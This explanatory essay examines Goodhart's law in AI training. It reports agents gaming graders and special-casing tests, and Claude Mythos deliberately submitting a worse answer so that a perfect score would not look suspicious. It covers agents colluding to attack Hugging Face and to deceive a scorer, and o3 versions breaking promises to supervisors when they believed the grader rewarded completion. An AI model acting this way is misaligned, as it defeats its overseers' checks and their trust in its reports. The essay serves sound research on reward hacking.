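Suppose an agent must find a function that never exceeds 1 and has the largest possible area under it, and a checker tests the limit at 1,000 evenly spaced points. This check is adequate for the smooth functions that people would normally try. A strong search could find a function that stays below 1 at every tested point and rises to a million between them. Its measured area would be enormous, and it would break the rule almost everywhere. The agent could find such a function without tampering with the checker or knowing where the points are.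 Testing more points would reduce the problem, but only a proof that the function also stays within the limit between them would remove it.

### Whether to expect disaster by default

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong claim is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because model capacity and data are limited and optimization stops early. The objective also never fully captures what people want, so the proxy will always differ somewhat from the goal.

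Maier and colleagues then apply the heavy-tail results of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which they take to mean that optimization stays useful only if that difference has a thinner tail than the goal. They consider a thinner tail unlikely because the difference can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Nobody can find in advance the point where optimization stops being useful, because the goal has no formula. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

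The argument is weakest where it infers a heavy tail from many dimensions. The sum of many small, independent errors is roughly normal, so its tail is thin. A heavy tail requires a few errors that can become enormous, or many that grow together. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Not knowing which family applies is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst family the most likely.

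Their examples include the boat that circled a lagoon for points and reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, that exploited flaws in a chess program's environment after concluding that they could not win legally. Both show agents gaming a proxy, but neither measures the tail of an error or shows the goal falling without limit.

The proposed limit is also hard to set because the breaking point is unknown. For ordinary software, a developer can keep optimizing, watch a held-out score and return to an earlier version if the score falls. Maier and colleagues worry about systems that resist correction, where the first clear sign of failure might come too late. Their argument therefore deserves less weight for failures that can be undone, such as those in *SpecBench*.

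The opposing view is that current failures are weak evidence about stronger optimizers. Yudkowsky's own account partly supports this, since an agent may behave well while its options are limited and switch to an extreme solution after it gains new ones. So mild failures now offer little reassurance, but for the same reason they don't confirm the forecast either. Codex stored its answers in a lookup table when it had no finished compiler to select. A more capable agent might finish the compiler, in which case the lookup table resulted from limited ability and was not a small version of the forecast disaster.

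Some critics doubt that real agents maximize. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, one commenter cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people settle for good-enough solutions, and another points out that limited time, energy and money rule out endless optimization. This describes many coding agents fairly well, since they stop when the tests pass or the budget runs out. Yudkowsky replies that an agent looking for a good-enough solution may accept an extreme one, particularly if some stage of its search favours it. The agent did not have to maximize the proxy to produce something worthless, since its lookup table passed only 97 per cent of the visible tests.

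Coding agents' present failures are probably weak evidence about whether strong optimizers will show the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Most of these failures come from unfinished work or from loopholes that a developer can close, and the tasks seldom give an agent anything valuable to destroy. Better experiments could provide stronger evidence.

| Experiment | Result that would support the strong claim | Result that would count against it |
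|---|---|---|
| Search much harder on an unlimited score, after blocking known tricks | The goal falls far below its starting value | The goal levels off or loses only part of its gain |
| Give the same task and grader to more capable models, where an honest solution cannot match the top proxy score | The goal gets worse as the models improve | More capable models do better on the goal |
| Close each loophole and repeat the search | New and equally harmful solutions keep winning | Honest solutions win after a few repairs |
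| Let the agent continue after it has a full score | It takes harmful steps to make the score more certain | It stops or does harmless checks |
| Put something valuable within reach that the score ignores | The agent sacrifices it for small gains in score | The agent leaves it intact |

The last experiment comes closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. A developer could put a copy of a customer database in the agent's workspace and ask for a faster date library. Some records would have to slow the library down, so that deleting or simplifying them would improve the score. She would then increase the search budget and count the records left intact. A control task in which the records don't affect speed would show how often the agent damages them by accident.

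## Adversarial Goodhart: agents that reason about their graders

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has a different goal from the regulator, knows something about the regulator's measure, and is competent enough to use that knowledge. Such an agent can cause the effect in a single run. Harder selection does not produce the effect by itself, and without such an agent a developer could search through a million candidates and find only the other kinds of failure. Selection can still contribute indirectly, because reinforcement learning may give a model the goal, the knowledge and the competence.

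### Where the rival goal comes from

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *adversarial misalignment* for cases in which the agent already had a goal of its own, unlike a cobra effect, in which the regulator's incentive creates the agent's goal.

Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, and the model then edits a test file. This is a cobra effect if passing tests is the model's only goal, and adversarial misalignment if the model passes tests to serve a different goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The edit looks the same in both cases. A better reward might fix the cobra effect, but a misaligned model could adapt to the new reward and keep its goal.

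Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate adversarial misalignment with a model named after Campbell's law. The regulator's measure is its goal plus an extra feature. The agent learns this measure, then sorts states by its own measure, which is the agent's goal multiplied by the same feature. Across all possible states, a high product doesn't indicate whether the agent's goal is high or low, since two negative numbers also multiply to a positive one. But the regulator then discards states where the extra feature is low. Among those that remain, a high product means the agent's goal is high too.

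For example, suppose the agent wants the date library to depend on a particular outside package, which is no use to the developer. It writes a hundred versions that read dates equally well. Half of them special-case some tests and half use the package. The two features are unrelated, so 25 versions have both, 25 have neither, and 50 have only one. The agent deletes those 50. Half of the remaining versions still use the package. The developer then keeps the top scorers, which are the versions that special-case tests, and all of them use the package. Without the deletions, only half of the top scorers would have used it.

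The agent discarded half of its candidates, which is about 0.7 nats of selection, slightly more than best-of-four. The rest of the selection came from the developer. Manheim and Garrabrant make the general point that even weak selection by an agent can hijack the regulator's selection.

### Agents that discuss their graders

Gao and colleagues judged the models of 2022 too weak to use adversarial strategies. By 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker had described models whose chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, contained a stated intention to cheat.

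Other models reason about grading more generally. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. It found that metagaming increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. The increase appeared in games and ability tests as well as alignment tests.

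*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples from versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during this training, before any safety training. In one, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and returned 4. The researchers chose such transcripts for their clarity, so they also measured how often the behaviour occurred. On tests designed to reveal it, two of the saved versions discussed the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. At least some of those actions therefore came without any stated reasoning about the grader.

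Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Special-casing a test requires only the expected answer, but here the model also anticipated how somebody might react to its score.

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so Anthropic has also looked for the belief in a model's internal activity. A blog post about the contrastive study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that one monitor of this activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

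Thinking about a grader does not guarantee a higher score, because a model may be wrong about what the grader rewards and so fail to exploit it. OpenAI points out that a model may recognise a test of alignment but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks when many of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

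METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI. They had AI agents label the motives in 100 transcripts, allowing more than one motive per agent. All the transcripts came from agents that joined during the busiest hour.

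| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to label each agent with one main motive, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading.

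The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. The agents worked together and found a way to produce the answers that the tasks asked for. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers reached by the wrong route, so they put enormous effort into deceiving it. OpenAI had not implemented this check, and METR's understanding is that the answers alone would have passed.

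The agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One noted this and decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found few signs that the agents wanted to hide from people, although they often reasoned about evading automated checks. An agent with a long-term plan against its developers would have more reason to worry about people, but METR cautions that its scans could have missed stronger examples.

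Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help others cheat. This behavior is harder to explain, since an agent that cared only about its own score, or only about finishing its own task, would not do this. However, several of these agents believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. Another agent cancelled an experiment when it judged the risk to its own task too high. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so helping may have been a habit from training.

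### A drive for reward or a habit of finishing tasks

People who agree about what agents do still disagree about why they do it. Some think reinforcement learning gives a model a drive for reward, or for whatever its grader approves of. Others think it leaves only a strong habit of finishing tasks. A reader took the second view of the Hugging Face attack in a comment on a post by the investigator Ajeya Cotra on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The reader suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped.

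In the LessWrong discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic argues that Claude Opus is obeying "an overpowering urge" and does not act as though it had a goal such as satisfying the user, or even fooling a judge. A researcher behind the contrastive study replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites the study as evidence.

The two views predict the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards finishing the task. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because models become suspicious. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

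Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. They trained one copy of each model on documents describing a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy writes list comprehensions minus the rate for the second.

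If the first copy writes list comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. Both copies read about list comprehensions, so that exposure alone would not explain the gap. The documents also rule out the assumption that users share the grader's taste, which could otherwise lead a model to write the same code.

The researchers measured gaps for three features of coding style on 14 sets of coding tasks. As o3's training continued, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, although the strength of this trend varied between task sets. The gaps changed comparatively little when the researchers set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation against one another, with no grader involved. Training had therefore done more than make the model more willing to follow authority in general.

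The next experiment tested honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. In one condition, the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty. In the other, they described the reverse.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
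|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A habit of finishing tasks can't easily explain the late version's behaviour. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time and so gave up the task, even though in the documents OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. A second test, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

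The late version usually broke its promise even before the fine-tuning, about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Believing that the grader valued honesty nearly stopped this. Both sets of documents may also have made honesty more prominent, which the researchers suspect is why the early version broke fewer promises after fine-tuning on either set. These results come from a single line of models without safety training, so they don't show how often the o3 that OpenAI released breaks promises.

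The contrastive study is more informative about goals than hiding the tests, because hiding them also removes the agent's ability to special-case them. In the study, both copies had the same tools and task and differed only in their beliefs.

The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified whom each version had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A Kimi K2.5 model that Redwood had trained in the same way showed a much smaller change.

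A model can hack without seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as skipped and never reasons about a grader. Many of the test edits and special cases that other researchers have counted could be of this kind, so a high hacking rate does not measure adversarial Goodhart.

### When hacking spreads or has permission

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking learned in production training environments had spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hacking can lead a model to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. The spread suggests that hacks are not always narrow tricks, since a habit of skipping tests should have no effect outside programming. But it does not show that the model learned to seek approval, because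 training that rewards cheating might instead teach a model to break rules in general, with no particular interest in graders.

In *inoculation prompting*, the training instructions tell the model that the hack is acceptable. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents undesirable generalisation from the hack. The result fits a drive for reward, because once the hack is allowed, following instructions and getting a high grade require the same action, and training no longer favours models that put the grade above the instructions. It fits the rule-breaking explanation equally well, because a model that has permission to hack is not practising disobedience.

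A third account links hacking to an internal state that corresponds to a task going badly, without requiring a rival goal or a settled habit. To look for this state, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, extracted a pattern of activity from three open models as the models processed everyday stories that did not involve hacking. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before a hack.

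Moderately reducing the pattern made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, and worked better than reducing similar patterns for desperation or for the impossibility of a task. A larger reduction made the agent read failing tests as passing, which suggests that the pattern carries information the agent needs and that suppressing it is a risky way to prevent hacking. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished hacking runs from honest successes but not from honest failures. For that model, it may simply reflect failure, which sometimes leads to a hack.

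This account would explain why cheating is so common on impossible tasks. It explains the o3 results less well, since changing what the model believed about the grader changed its behaviour on the same task. However, the two studies used different models, and both explanations could be right.

### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to influence how the scorer would judge them. If capable agents do this regularly, improving an evaluation may not be enough to keep it reliable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) examines this possibility with a model from economics. In the model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. The more the agent's behaviour follows the score, the less effort it puts into the aspects the evaluation omits.

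Wang and Huang prove a version of this for any fixed evaluation, a case they call the *Goodhart regime*. The proof assumes only that the agent behaves as if it gave the score some weight, not that it has a hidden goal. In the *Campbell regime*, the agent also works to make its output harder to evaluate, so the evaluation covers less than before.

One conjecture is that an agent moves from the Goodhart regime to the Campbell regime when its capability passes a threshold, because honest work brings diminishing returns. Suppose that b hours of honest work add 2√b points to an agent's score, while each hour spent making the code harder to check adds a quarter of a point. Honest work adds more points per hour for the first 16 hours, and fewer after that. An agent with 9 hours therefore spends them all on honest work, while an agent with 25 hours spends 16 on honest work and 9 on making the code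 harder to check.

The developer gains nothing from the extra 9 hours, and if the obscure code is harder for her to maintain, she is worse off with the more capable agent. Wang and Huang's second conjecture is that a more capable agent can produce a worse result for the person it works for, a situation called a "capability trap".

Wang and Huang do not claim to have proved either conjecture. Both assume that an evaluation's coverage stays the same or shrinks as agents become more capable. The switch also requires that agents can invest effort in degrading the evaluation. A full proof would still have to show that the advantage of degrading the evaluation grows steadily enough to produce a single threshold, which they have not verified in general. The assumption about coverage excludes developers who improve their evaluations as their models improve, as the Qwen Team argues they must.

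The Hugging Face incident resembles the Campbell regime but doesn't confirm the threshold. Wang and Huang mean outputs that are hard to assess, but the agents also tried to tamper with the records and the scoring process. More importantly, an agent with an impossible task gains nothing from honest work, so in the example above it would start obscuring its code in the first hour, however little capability it had. Claude Mythos's deliberately imperfect answer is closer to what Wang and Huang describe, because the model made its output less likely to arouse suspicion, but one case can't show how the behaviour varies with capability.

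### Observed behaviour and inferred goals

Researchers have observed agents reasoning about their graders and acting on the conclusions. For o3, they have also shown that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, so the reasoning doesn't just describe decisions the model would have made anyway. This is good evidence for at least a cobra effect in those versions of o3, since the tendency to follow the grader grew as OpenAI trained the model with rewards from a grader.

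The claim that agents have a stable goal opposed to their developers' is an inference, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Højmark and colleagues measure how strongly a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, but this does not show the model's ultimate goal. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake. Or it might be adversarially misaligned and seek approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding retraining. Either kind of model would do what the grader rewards as long as the grader could affect it.

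The tendency may also depend on the situation. Højmark and colleagues expect that a model could reason about graders on agentic tasks that resemble its training and rely on simpler habits in ordinary conversation. Such a model would have a goal only in some settings, whereas forecasts of a treacherous AI assume a more consistent goal.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong discussion, describes honesty tests as the traditional way to find out whether a model seeks reward for its own sake. Such tests don't settle the question for the model under discussion, because almost any interaction with it set off long reasoning about the environment's real purpose, including what its testers would want it to think they wanted. One can read nearly any motive into such a transcript. A better test would observe what the model does when it is convinced that no grader can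 affect it, but a model this suspicious is very hard to convince.
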